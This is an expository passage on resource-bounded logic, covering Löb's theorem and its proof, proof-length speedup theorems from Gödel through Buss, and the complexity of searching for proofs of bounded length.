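# Resource-bounded logic: proof length, speedup theorems and bounded versions of Löb's theorem

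## Provability with and without a limit on length

Resource-bounded logic is the study of what formal theories can prove when proofs must be short or the search for them must be fast. The best-known theorems of mathematical logic, such as Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and Martin Löb's theorem of 1955, set no such limit. They are about whether a proof exists at all, so a proof too long to fit in the observable universe counts as much as one that fits on a page. But a mathematician, a theorem-proving program or a pair of programs reading each other's code will only find proofs up to some length, and it is not obvious which conclusions of these theorems still hold for them.

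*The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák 1998) describes the field as a quantitative study of proofs, which asks whether a theorem has a proof and also whether anybody could write that proof down or have a computer check it. Pudlák's ideal result would show that some famous open conjecture, such as P ≠ NP, has no short proof in a standard theory such as ZF set theory, but he thought that goal very distant. Lower bounds on proof length then existed only for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak proof systems. Many of the sharpest results concern sentences about proofs, and stating these results requires some machinery from the theory of provability without a length limit.

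### Theories, proofs and codes

A formal theory has a precisely defined language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. A computer must be able to check whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step obeys the rules. A formal proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule; the last formula is the theorem. The most familiar rule is modus ponens, which yields B from A and A → B. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory is useless because it proves every sentence.

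Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the natural numbers. Its language has symbols for zero, the successor function S (add one), addition and multiplication. A few axioms govern these symbols, and PA also has an induction axiom for every formula: if the formula holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a program can easily recognise them. From here on, T stands for PA or any consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can recognise, and "T ⊢ φ" means that φ has a proof in T.

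PA is a theory of numbers, and Gödel found a way to express facts about proofs in it. He assigned a number to every symbol and used elementary number theory to encode sequences of numbers as single numbers. Every formula φ then has a code, its Gödel number ⌜φ⌝, and so does every proof. A mechanical computation can check whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another, and T can reproduce any such computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) expresses this relation, and that T proves every true numerical instance of it and refutes every false one. The sentence □φ abbreviates "there is a number x such that Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝)".

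□φ and T ⊢ φ are easy to confuse. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes T ⊢ φ, our assertion from outside T that a proof of φ exists in T, from □φ, a sentence of arithmetic. □φ can appear as a line in a proof in T, and T may or may not be able to prove it.

### The derivability conditions

Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem need very little information about □. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the standard list, which Löb distilled from a more complicated set that Hilbert and Bernays had used in 1939:

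- Necessitation: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- Distribution: T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- Inner necessitation: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Necessitation holds because any actual proof has a code that T can check. Distribution holds because a proof of φ → χ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of χ with one application of modus ponens. Inner necessitation comes from carrying out the argument for necessitation inside T. It usually takes the most work to establish, since T has to prove a general fact about all proofs instead of checking a particular one.

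The conditions exclude some formulas that pick out exactly the theorems of T. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant of □ under which φ counts as provable only if it has a proof whose code is smaller than that of any proof of ¬φ. If T is consistent, this variant picks out the same sentences as □. Yet T can prove the consistency statement built from Rosser's variant, so whether Gödel's second theorem applies to a formula depends on how the formula expresses provability, as well as on which sentences it is true of.

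### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1, so the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if T is consistent, it does not prove this sentence.

A less familiar consequence is that T never proves that a sentence is unprovable. Since ⊥ → φ is logically valid, necessitation and distribution give T ⊢ □⊥ → □φ. If T proved ¬□φ, it would therefore also prove ¬□⊥.

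Löb's theorem grew out of a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked about a sentence equivalent to its own provability: does the theory prove it or not? Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it does, and at a referee's suggestion he stated the result in a more general form:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

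According to Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it already proves φ. This seems odd at first, since everything PA proves is true of the numbers. Gödel's second theorem is the case where φ is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥.

The idea behind the proof appears in a paradox at the end of Löb's paper. Let A be any sentence, and let B be the sentence "If this sentence is ..." Suppose B is true. Then the conditional holds and its "if" part is satisfied, so A is true. This shows that if B is true then A is true, which is what B states. So B is true, and hence A is true. Since A could be any sentence, every sentence would be true. If we replace "true" with "provable", the reasoning no longer leads to this absurdity and becomes a proof.

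We build the analogue of B inside T using the diagonal lemma, by which every formula F(x) with one free variable has a sentence ψ such that T ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝). We take F(x) to be "if the formula with code x is provable, then φ". If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then each line below is a theorem of T.

| Line | Theorem of T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | from 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | **necessitation**, applied to 2 |
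| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | **distribution**, applied to 3 |
| 5 | □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ) | **distribution** |
| 6 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | from 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □ψ → □□ψ | **inner necessitation** |
| 8 | □ψ → □φ | from 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 10 | □ψ → φ | from 8 and 9 |
| 11 | ψ | from 1 and 10 |
| 12 | □ψ | **necessitation**, applied to 11 |
| 13 | φ | from 10 and 12 |

Löb derived line 8 more intuitively. If ψ is a theorem, then so is □ψ, and hence so is φ. Formalising this argument in T gives □ψ → □φ.

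Lines 3, 4, 5, 7 and 12 use the derivability conditions. Without a limit on length, the symbols these steps add don't matter. With a limit, every □ needs a number bounding the length of the proof, and these numbers grow. Line 12, for instance, turns the existing proof of ψ into a proof that ψ has a proof. The obvious way to do this is to write out the code of the old proof and verify it, which takes symbols. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, set out a form of Löb's theorem that keeps track of these lengths. In September 2026, Levine still listed as an open question how many symbols a proof of φ may need, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols.

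### Counting steps and counting symbols

One can measure a proof by its number of steps (lines) or its number of symbols. A proof never has more lines than symbols, but a single line can be enormous. Critch gives the example of a three-line proof whose first line would not fit on any physical computer, and it would be misleading to call that proof short. The two measures also differ in ordinary cases. Once T has proved that φ(x) holds for every x, it takes the same few steps to conclude φ(5) or φ(1,000,000), but the number of symbols depends on the length of the number's name. Proof length below means the number of symbols, unless the text mentions steps.

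How long that name is depends on the notation. The textbook language of PA has only unary numerals: 5 is SSSSS0, and 1,000,000 is a 0 with a million S's in front of it, 1,000,001 symbols in all. In binary, 1,000,000 is

11110100001001000000,

which is 20 digits. PA has no digits as such, but Pudlák shows how to get the same economy from addition and multiplication, by nesting: 5 becomes 1 + 2·(0 + 2·1). Treated this way, 1,000,000 takes 113 symbols if one counts 0, 1 and 2 as single symbols, and 234 if one spells out 1 as S0 and 2 as (S0 + S0). In general a binary numeral for n needs a number of symbols proportional to log n.

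Without binary numerals, most questions about short proofs would have uninformative answers. Any proof of a sentence that mentions n would contain the name of n, which has more than n symbols in unary. The sentence □φ contains the name of φ's Gödel number. If φ has 100 symbols, that number has at least about 100 binary digits, so its unary name would have something like 2¹⁰⁰ symbols.

The length of the shortest proof also depends on the choice of axioms and rules, since two sets of axioms can have the same theorems but very different proofs of them, so the system has to be fixed at the start. For most purposes the choice matters little. Pudlák reports that a proof of k symbols in one commonly used system can be translated into a proof of at most about kᶜ symbols in another, for some fixed c. (Systems that forbid the use of lemmas are an exception.) Such a translation can change the exact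 number of symbols but not whether proof length grows polynomially. Critch, who wants his counts to resemble those of real theorem provers, also allows a proof to introduce abbreviations, so that a long expression has to be written in full only once.

### Provability within a budget

If we measure proof length in symbols, both notions of provability have length-limited versions. We write ⊢_k φ to state, from outside the theory, that φ has a proof in T with at most k symbols. □_k φ is the arithmetical sentence that expresses this, namely that some number codes a proof of φ that has at most k symbols when written in the language of T. We call k the budget.

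A limit makes provability something one can settle by a finite search. There are only finitely many strings of at most k symbols, and a program can test each of them. Three statements about such a search are easy to confuse:

- not ⊢_k φ: φ has no proof within the budget.
- ⊢_k ¬φ: the negation of φ has a proof within the budget.
- T ⊢ ¬□_k φ: the theory proves that φ has no proof within the budget.

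Let φ be 2 + 2 = 4 and let k be 3. Every proof of φ ends with φ, which has more than three symbols, so φ has no proof of three symbols or fewer. Its negation has no proof of any length, because φ is a theorem and T is consistent. T also proves ¬□_3 φ, by checking that no string of up to three symbols is a proof of φ. A failed search is therefore no evidence against φ. But if ⊢_k ¬φ holds, a search for a proof of φ will fail under every length limit, because T is consistent.

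In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) build programs around such a search. Their search function returns True exactly when φ has a proof of at most k symbols. They assume that the proof system is sound (it proves only truths), so True guarantees that φ holds. False guarantees only that ⊢_k φ fails, and φ may still be true, or even provable at length k + 1.

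Since T is consistent, φ has no proof within k exactly when T proves that φ has no proof within k. If no such proof exists, T can confirm this by checking the strings one after another. If one does exist, T can verify it and, being consistent, will not also prove the opposite. However, the proofs that T needs in the two cases can differ greatly in length. When φ has a proof of at most k symbols, T has a fairly short proof of □_k φ, which gives the code of that proof and checks it. Pudlák shows that, with a suitable formalisation, this takes a number of symbols polynomial in k, even in Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory that is roughly PA without induction. The obvious proof of ¬□_k φ has to rule out every string within the budget, and with an alphabet of 20 symbols and a budget of 100 there are more than 10¹³⁰ of them. A program with budget k can thus search for a proof of φ and fail,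 with no hope of finding a proof within the same budget that the search was bound to fail.

Still, T can in principle prove every true sentence of the form ¬□_k φ, whereas it proves no sentence of the form ¬□φ.

The most important case is φ = ⊥. Let Con_T(n) be the sentence ¬□_n ⊥, which expresses that no proof in T with at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Since T is consistent, Con_T(n) is true for every n, and T can prove each instance by checking every string of up to n symbols. But T does not prove "for all n, Con_T(n)". Every proof has finite length, so that sentence expresses the full consistency of T, which T cannot prove by Gödel's second theorem. These facts are compatible because each instance has its own proof, which requires a longer check as n grows, and no finite proof can contain infinitely many checks.

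Gödel's second theorem therefore does not stop T from proving that it has no contradictions up to any particular length. Any obstacle for a reasoner with finite resources must lie in the length of the proof. Written with a binary numeral, Con_T(n) has about log n symbols plus a constant, while the proof by checking every string is exponentially long in n. For n = 1,000,000, the sentence fits in a few paragraphs, but that proof is too long for anyone to write out. A cleverer argument might be far shorter, and between 1979 and 2017 logicians learned a good deal about how much shorter it can be. Pudlák singles out these sentences as an exception, since concrete examples with nontrivial bounds are generally lacking. How long must such proofs be, and would a stronger theory shorten them?

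## 1936 to 1994: Gödel's claim that stronger theories shorten proofs

A stronger theory proves sentences that a weaker one does not, and it can also have much shorter proofs of sentences that both prove. Gödel drew attention to these shorter proofs in 1936, in a two-page note, *Über die Länge von Beweisen* ("On the length of proofs").

The note compares systems of arithmetic of different orders. PA is first-order arithmetic, whose variables stand only for numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds variables for sets of such sets, and so on. Each system proves everything the one below it proves, and also proves that the lower system is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the lower system cannot prove its own consistency.

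Gödel claimed that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of order-i arithmetic has a proof with k steps in arithmetic of order i + 1, while all its proofs in order-i arithmetic have more than f(k) steps. For example, if f(k) is 2ᵏ and the higher-order proof has 100 steps, every lower-order proof of the theorem has more than 10³⁰ steps.

Gödel measured the length of a proof in steps and gave no proof of his claim, as Buss (2021) recounts in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*. If length is measured in symbols, the claim can be proved with a variant of Gödel's unprovable sentence. The version for steps took much longer to prove.

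### A sentence whose shortest proof has a googolplex of symbols

Gödel's sentence of 1931 expresses that it has no proof at all. We can weaken it by adding a limit on length. Let N be a googolplex, which is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence γ such that PA proves

γ ↔ "no proof of γ in PA has fewer than N symbols".

This γ is short if N has a short definition. Exponentiation is definable in PA, so a fairly short formula can define N even when N is a googolplex, whose binary numeral has about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ digits. Buss notes that formulas defining very large numbers give short true sentences whose proofs are all very long.

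Suppose PA had a proof of γ with fewer than N symbols. PA can verify any actual proof, so it would prove that γ has a proof that short. That statement is equivalent to ¬γ, so PA would prove both γ and ¬γ. Since PA is consistent, no such proof exists. Every proof of γ therefore has at least N symbols, and since γ expresses exactly this, γ is true.

Up to this point the argument is Gödel's from 1931, with a bound on proof length added. Unlike the 1931 sentence, γ has a proof in PA, which consists of checking every string with fewer than N symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof of γ. This proof is vastly longer than N symbols. There may be much shorter ones, but none with fewer than N symbols.

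Now add to PA the axiom ¬□⊥, which expresses that PA is consistent. Consistency was the only thing we assumed about PA in showing that γ is true, and PA can carry out the same reasoning about itself:

1. ¬γ → □γ, because a proof with fewer than N symbols is a proof.
2. ¬γ → □¬γ, because if such a proof exists, PA can verify it. The justification is the same as for inner necessitation.
3. ¬γ → □⊥, from 1 and 2.
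4. ¬□⊥ → γ, from 3.

With the new axiom, γ follows from line 4 by modus ponens. The proof doesn't require going through the strings one at a time, so its length depends on how many symbols it takes to define N, and hardly at all on how large N is. A fully formal version would be long by everyday standards because it has to spell out the coding of proofs, but its length would be far below a googolplex. Second-order arithmetic proves ¬□⊥, so it also has a short proof of γ.

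PA alone also has a short proof of □γ, the sentence expressing that γ is provable. If γ is false, then γ has a short proof, by the meaning of γ. If γ is true, then checking all the strings yields a proof. Either way γ is provable, and this argument has a short formalization in PA, although the shortest proof of γ itself has at least a googolplex of symbols. Rohit Parikh described gaps of this kind in 1971. According to Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, Parikh showed that the gap between the shortest proof of a sentence and the shortest proof of its provability can exceed any primitive recursive function, a class that includes towers of exponentials.

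We can prove the claim for every computable function f by using a family of such sentences instead of one. Let N_m be a number larger than all of f(1), f(2), …, f(m), and build γ_m from N_m the way we built γ from N. Every proof of γ_m in PA has at least N_m symbols. In PA with the axiom ¬□⊥, the proofs of the different γ_m differ only in the name of m, so their length is a constant plus some multiple of log m. Once m is large enough, this length, ℓ, is less than m, so f(ℓ) < N_m. Every proof of γ_m in PA therefore has more than f(ℓ) symbols.

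### Almost any new axiom will do

The googolplex sentence might suggest that speedup comes from being able to prove consistency. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski (1971), in *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms*, showed that it is much more common than that. Let α be the sentence we add to a theory T as a new axiom. A theory is decidable if some algorithm determines, for every sentence, whether the theory proves it. The theorem is:

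If T + ¬α is undecidable, then there is no computable function f such that every theorem of T with a proof of k symbols in T + α has a proof of at most f(k) symbols in T.

Pudlák presents the proof in a few lines. Suppose there were such a function f, which we may take to be increasing. Then we could use it to decide T + ¬α. Given any sentence φ, consider the sentence "α or φ".

T + α proves "α or φ", since α is an axiom. The proof consists of little more than α followed by "α or φ", so we can calculate an upper bound k on its length from the two sentences. If T also proves "α or φ", then by our assumption it has a proof with at most f(k) symbols. We can therefore determine whether T proves "α or φ" by computing f(k) and checking every string up to that length.

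But T proves "α or φ" exactly when T + ¬α proves φ. We would therefore have an algorithm that decides T + ¬α, which is undecidable by hypothesis. So f does not exist.

The hypothesis is easy to satisfy in arithmetic, because every consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic is undecidable. If such a theory T does not prove α, then T + ¬α is consistent and therefore undecidable. So adding any axiom that T does not already prove shortens some proofs beyond any computable bound.

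Suppose one program searches for proofs in PA, and a second searches for proofs in PA plus an extra axiom. The theorem implies that no computable rule for increasing the first program's budget will let it find every theorem of PA that the second program finds.

van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, traced the effect to an elementary fact about computation. We can think of a theory as a program that halts on exactly its theorems, with the length of the shortest proof as its running time. Suppose a computable f did bound the savings. For each theorem of the stronger theory we could find a proof, apply f to its length, and search the weaker theory up to that bound. If the search failed, the sentence would be unprovable in the weaker theory. In this way we could list all the sentences that the stronger theory proves and the weaker one does not. For the theories in question no program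 can produce that list. A related argument in *A Note on the Decidability of the Necessity of Axioms* (2014) concerns two fragments of PA, one with more induction than the other: no algorithm decides which theorems of the stronger fragment the weaker one already proves.

Manuel Blum proved a speedup theorem for computer programs in the 1960s. Some computable functions have no fastest program, because for each program that computes them there is another that is dramatically faster on almost all inputs. Michael Arbib investigated whether speedup in logic is a case of Blum's theorem. Apparently it is not, and van Emde Boas considered the logical version much simpler.

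### Why counting steps took until 1994

Buss credits Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, and Andrzej Mostowski's 1952 book on Gödel's theory, with proving Gödel's claim for proof length measured in symbols. Their arguments do not carry over to length measured in steps. Both the googolplex sentence and the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem rely on checking every proof up to some length. Because a line can be any length, infinitely many proofs can have at most k steps, so a search through them might never end.

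Counting steps rather than symbols also makes a more extreme kind of speedup possible. The stronger theory may prove infinitely many sentences in at most 1,000 steps each, while the weaker theory proves them all but with no upper limit on the number of steps it needs. Logicians call this unbounded speedup. It implies Gödel's claim, because no function, computable or not, can bound the length of the weaker theory's shortest proofs in terms of the stronger theory's. Unbounded speedup can't occur when length is counted in symbols. Only finitely many sentences have a proof of at most 1,000 symbols in the stronger theory, so there is a maximum length for the shortest proofs of those that the weaker theory also proves, even if no algorithm can calculate it.

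Whether it occurs depends on how we write down the axioms. In his survey of Parikh's work, Buss describes a way to axiomatise arithmetic so that every theorem has a proof with the same small number of steps. For each theorem A, take a number m that codes an ordinary proof of A, and adopt as an axiom

A and (m = m).

A computer can recognise these axioms, since it can decode m and check the proof. A then follows from its axiom in a fixed number of steps, however long its original proof was, so no other theory can have unbounded speedup over this one. The trick doesn't help if we count symbols, because the name of m is at least about as long as the proof it codes.

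To exclude such tricks, Parikh required the axioms and rules to be schematic, meaning that all of them come from a finite list of patterns by substituting formulas, terms and variables. The usual induction axioms of PA all fit one such pattern.

In 1973 Parikh proved that second-order arithmetic has unbounded speedup over first-order arithmetic, in systems where successor is the only function symbol and relations express addition and multiplication. Second-order arithmetic proves that first-order arithmetic is consistent. From this it can conclude, in a fixed number of steps for any particular n, that no proof of length up to n ends in a contradiction. First-order arithmetic proves each of these instances too. If a fixed number of steps were enough for all of them, then by another theorem of Parikh's, first-order arithmetic would prove its own consistency, which it does not. Parikh later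 extended the result to all higher orders. In 1989 Jan Krajíček proved Gödel's claim for languages in which every function symbol takes a single argument.

Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave what he described as the first publicly known proof of Gödel's claim for ordinary arithmetic, which has two-argument function symbols for addition and multiplication. He proved unbounded speedup at every order. The result holds even if all propositional tautologies are axioms, so the extra steps in the weaker theory are not just routine propositional logic.

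Buss needed an infinite family of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that the stronger theory proves in a fixed number of steps. Parikh had used statements of consistency up to n, but Buss remarks that these don't seem to work here. He returned to self-reference and chose sentences that, like γ, express that they have no short proof in the weaker theory, with length now measured in steps. He also used a theorem of Yuri Matiyasevich, Julia Robinson, Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam, which lets one translate the question of whether a computer search ever succeeds into whether a certain polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. This gives the sentences φ_j a simple logical form and helps keep the stronger theory's proofs within a fixed number of steps.

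Buss also gave a second proof, loosely based on a method of Richard Statman's, that avoids self-reference. Statman's work had led to a counterpart of the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem for proof length measured in steps, and Buss improved that result. As Pudlák states the theorem, if T has finitely many axiom schemas and neither proves nor refutes a sentence α, then T + α has unbounded speedup over T. Many different new axioms therefore shorten proofs by this measure too.

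### An example about trees

The sentences discussed so far are either about their own proofs or have the form "α or φ". Harvey Friedman found examples in ordinary combinatorics. One, which Craig Smoryński discussed in 1982, is a finite form of Joseph Kruskal's theorem about trees.

A rooted tree is a finite branching diagram with one vertex marked as the root. Roughly, one tree embeds in another if we can find a copy of it there after stretching some of its edges into longer paths. Kruskal's theorem is that in every infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree embeds in a later one. Friedman's sentence is:

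There is a number n such that, in every sequence of rooted trees T₁, …, Tₙ where each Tₖ has at most k + 10 vertices, some tree embeds in a later one.

This follows from Kruskal's theorem. If no n worked, there would be sequences of every finite length in which no tree embeds in a later one. For each k, only finitely many trees have at most k + 10 vertices, so a standard argument would combine these finite sequences into an infinite one with the same property, contradicting Kruskal's theorem. Second-order arithmetic can prove Kruskal's theorem and carry out this argument, so it has a short proof of Friedman's sentence.

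PA also proves the sentence. Since it is true, some particular n works, and for that n there are only finitely many sequences of trees to check. But the shortest proof in PA has at least 2^(2^(2^…)) symbols, where the tower contains a thousand 2s. A tower of five 2s is already 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has almost 20,000 digits. This is roughly because a PA proof that some n exists yields an upper bound on the smallest such n, and the smallest n here is larger than any bound a shorter proof could yield.

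Friedman's example shows that an enormous speedup doesn't require self-reference. Whether the example is a natural theorem is partly a matter of taste. Kruskal's theorem is certainly natural, but hardly anyone would have studied sequences of trees with at most k + 10 vertices for their own sake. The example is in slight tension with Pudlák's remark that for strong theories we have lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, unless it counts as artificial too.

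### Which theorems become shorter

The Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem applies to so many axioms, including false ones, that we learn little from it about the value of any one of them. For example, PA does not prove □⊥, the false sentence that PA is inconsistent. Adding □⊥ as an axiom therefore shortens proofs of theorems of PA beyond any computable bound, as does adding the true sentence ¬□⊥.

This is because the sentences in the proof are disjunctions "α or φ" that have only long proofs in T. Adding α as an axiom makes them trivial to prove, since α is the first half of each. If α is false and T proves only truths, then φ is true, but the short proof gives us no information about φ. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a mathematician who adopts a new axiom will find shorter proofs of the results she cares about.

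van Emde Boas had another doubt about whether speedup matters for the practice of mathematics. The theorems whose proofs shrink may have had such long proofs to begin with that even the shortened versions are out of reach. Replacing a proof of 2^(2^1000) symbols by one of 2^1000 is a huge saving, but nobody could write down either. This objection doesn't apply to the googolplex sentence, which has a proof of manageable size in the stronger theory. It does apply to the general theorem, which doesn't tell us how long the shorter proofs are and so doesn't guarantee anything for a reasoner with a budget of, say, a million symbols.

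For some classes of sentences, a new axiom shortens proofs very little. One example is Ramsey's theorem for pairs, which implies that if we colour every pair of natural numbers red or blue, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs the same colour. *Ramsey’s theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size* (2023) shows that when this principle is added to a weak theory of numbers and sets, an algorithm can convert any proof of a sentence of a certain restricted logical form into one that doesn't use the principle, with only a polynomial increase in size. Over a still weaker base theory, however, the principle can shorten proofs of another restricted class of sentences by more than any fixed number of nested exponentials.

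The polynomial bound is compatible with the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski. Adding Ramsey's theorem still shortens the proofs of some theorems of the first base theory beyond any computable bound, but those theorems must fall outside the restricted class. How much a stronger theory shortens proofs therefore depends on which sentences we want to prove and which theory we start from.

Pudlák found the speedup theorems disturbing for a different reason. They meant that even his ideal result, a proof that P ≠ NP has no short proof in ZF, might not explain why nobody has managed to prove P ≠ NP. Mathematicians who accept ZF also tend to accept that ZF is consistent, and adding that one axiom makes some proofs much shorter. A proof of P ≠ NP might be among them. Pudlák thought it more reasonable to study weak theories as well, and to find out which of them are adequate for which problems,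 than to look for lower bounds in theories as strong as possible.

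## 1956 to 1995: how hard it is to find a proof of a given length

The speedup theorems compare the lengths of shortest proofs, but they don't cover how long it takes to find those proofs. Gödel raised that question in March 1956, twenty years after his note on speedup, in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, who died the following year. According to Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, the letter came to light only around 1989.

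### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one operation at a time. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such machine can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. However, a machine can decide whether a formula has a proof of at most k symbols, because the search is finite. Let t(k) be the largest number of operations that the best possible machine takes to do this for any formula. Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, asked how fast t(k) grows.

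Gödel wrote that one can show t(k) is at least c·k for some constant c. He then considered what would follow if some machine needed only about c·k operations, or c·k². A mathematician with a yes-or-no question could choose k so large that a longer proof would be of no use to anyone, and run the machine on the statement and on its negation. If the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking further about the question. Machines could then do all of a mathematician's work on such questions, apart from choosing the axioms. The theorem of Church and Turing wouldn't rule this out, because it concerns proofs of unlimited length, which human mathematicians don't find either.

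Gödel thought it entirely possible that t(k) grows this slowly, partly because he knew of no way to get more than the linear lower bound by adapting the proof of undecidability. He also noted that a machine of this kind would only have to reduce the work from N trials to about log N or (log N)² operations, and that mathematicians had already found reductions this large for other problems. His example was deciding whether some square number leaves a given remainder when divided by a given prime. Repeated use of the law of quadratic reciprocity settles this without trying the squares one by one. He wondered whether a similar reduction was possible for testing whether a number is prime. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena showed that it was, with a test whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits.

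To see how large the saving would be for proofs, take an alphabet of 20 symbols and a limit of k = 50. This is a tiny budget, less than half of the 113 symbols that a binary numeral for 1,000,000 takes up. The number of strings to try is

20 + 20² + … + 20⁵⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁶⁵.

A computer that tested 10¹⁸ strings per second would need about 10⁴⁷ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Raising the limit to 51 would make the search 20 times longer. But if N is 1.2 × 10⁶⁵, then log N (to base 2) is about 216 and (log N)² is about 47,000, so a machine that needed only a small multiple of (log N)² operations would finish almost at once.

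A program could generate only proofs by starting from the axioms and applying the rules. This avoids most of the 10⁶⁵ strings, but the number of proofs with at most k symbols still grows exponentially with k.

### P, NP and short proofs

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A program can check a 50-symbol proof in a fraction of a second, and the time grows only polynomially with the length of the proof.

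Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of problems. A problem is in P if a machine can answer every instance of it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of operations is at most some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. A problem is in NP if every instance whose answer is "yes" has a reasonably short piece of evidence that a machine can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) lists P ≠ NP among the open questions of mathematics.

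Whether a formula has a proof of at most k symbols is a question in NP, since the proof itself is the evidence for a "yes". Here we measure time against k, as Gödel did. If we measured it against the number of digits in k, writing down a proof of k symbols could take exponential time. When the answer is "no", nobody knows of comparably short evidence that is always available. This is the asymmetry we met earlier between proofs of □_k φ and proofs of ¬□_k φ.

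Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that this problem is NP-complete, so every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for deciding whether a formula has a proof of k symbols would therefore give one for every problem in NP, so a machine of the kind Gödel had in mind can exist only if P = NP. Urquhart remarks that one can read the letter as the first formulation of the P versus NP question. Gödel hoped for more than P = NP, however. If t(k) grew like k¹⁰⁰, P would equal NP, but the machine would be no use to a mathematician.

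The problem is NP-complete even for propositional logic, where a truth table shows whether a formula is a theorem. The difficulty of finding short proofs therefore doesn't come from the undecidability of first-order logic.

### How much Buss proved about the search time

NP-completeness gives no lower bound on t(k) unless we assume that P ≠ NP. Buss also proved lower bounds without this assumption. One of them is that no ordinary, deterministic Turing machine decides in o(k) time whether a formula has a proof of at most k symbols, which confirmed Gödel's claim in the letter. A running time is o(k) if it eventually falls below every fixed fraction of k, such as k/10 or k/1,000.

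Buss's second bound is for nondeterministic machines, which can guess a proof and then check it. Such a machine accepts an input if some sequence of guesses leads it to accept. Stephen Cook had conjectured, in a letter to the logician Hao Wang, that even these machines can't solve the problem in o(k/log k) time, and Buss proved it.

The proof, which Buss outlined in a 2021 lecture, uses a self-referential formula much like the googolplex sentence. Suppose a machine M solved the problem in o(k) time. Then for any small fraction δ, M would finish within δk operations once k is large enough. Take a formula F that expresses "M does not accept F within δk operations", where M is searching for proofs of at most k symbols.

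1. If M accepted F, then F would have a proof, so it would be true, and M would not have accepted it. So M does not accept F.
2. F is therefore true, and one can prove it by describing what M does during those δk operations.
3. If this proof has at most k symbols, M should have accepted F, so M gives a wrong answer.

The hard part is fitting the description of M's run into k symbols, because writing out the tape after every operation would take roughly k² symbols. Buss divided the tape into blocks of about log k symbols and the run into periods of about log k operations, and arranged for the machine to stay within two neighbouring blocks during each period. The proof then only has to describe what happens at the roughly k/log k boundaries between periods, which takes a small fraction of k symbols. A proof of k symbols has little room to describe a run much longer than k operations, which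 fits Gödel's remark that this method gave him only a linear bound.

These bounds are very far from exponential. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Limit k | Nondeterministic lower bound, k/log k | Deterministic lower bound, k | Gödel's quadratic machine, k² | Trying every string, 20ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 50 | 2,500 | 10⁶⁵ |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10¹³⁰¹ |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 10¹² | 10¹³⁰¹⁰³⁰ |

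Buss's lower bounds do not rule out Gödel's quadratic machine, or even a linear one. The argument against such machines is that their existence would imply P = NP, which most researchers in the field don't believe.

Buss also argues informally against Gödel's optimism. His first premise is that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together. His second is that some of this difficulty takes the form of questions about whether a statement has a proof of at most k symbols, where k is not excessively large. He concludes that no machine can reliably answer such questions in feasible time. The conclusion follows, but the first premise is a generalisation from experience, and someone who shared Gödel's optimism could reply that we find mathematics hard only because we haven't yet found the fast method. Dean and Naibo defend a related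 argument. One of their premises is that the formal complexity of deciding provability accurately measures how difficult it is to settle open questions. This premise is also open to doubt, because complexity classifications concern the hardest formulas, and the formulas mathematicians care about could be easier. Buss's second premise addresses this doubt, but he doesn't prove it.

### When the limit is on steps

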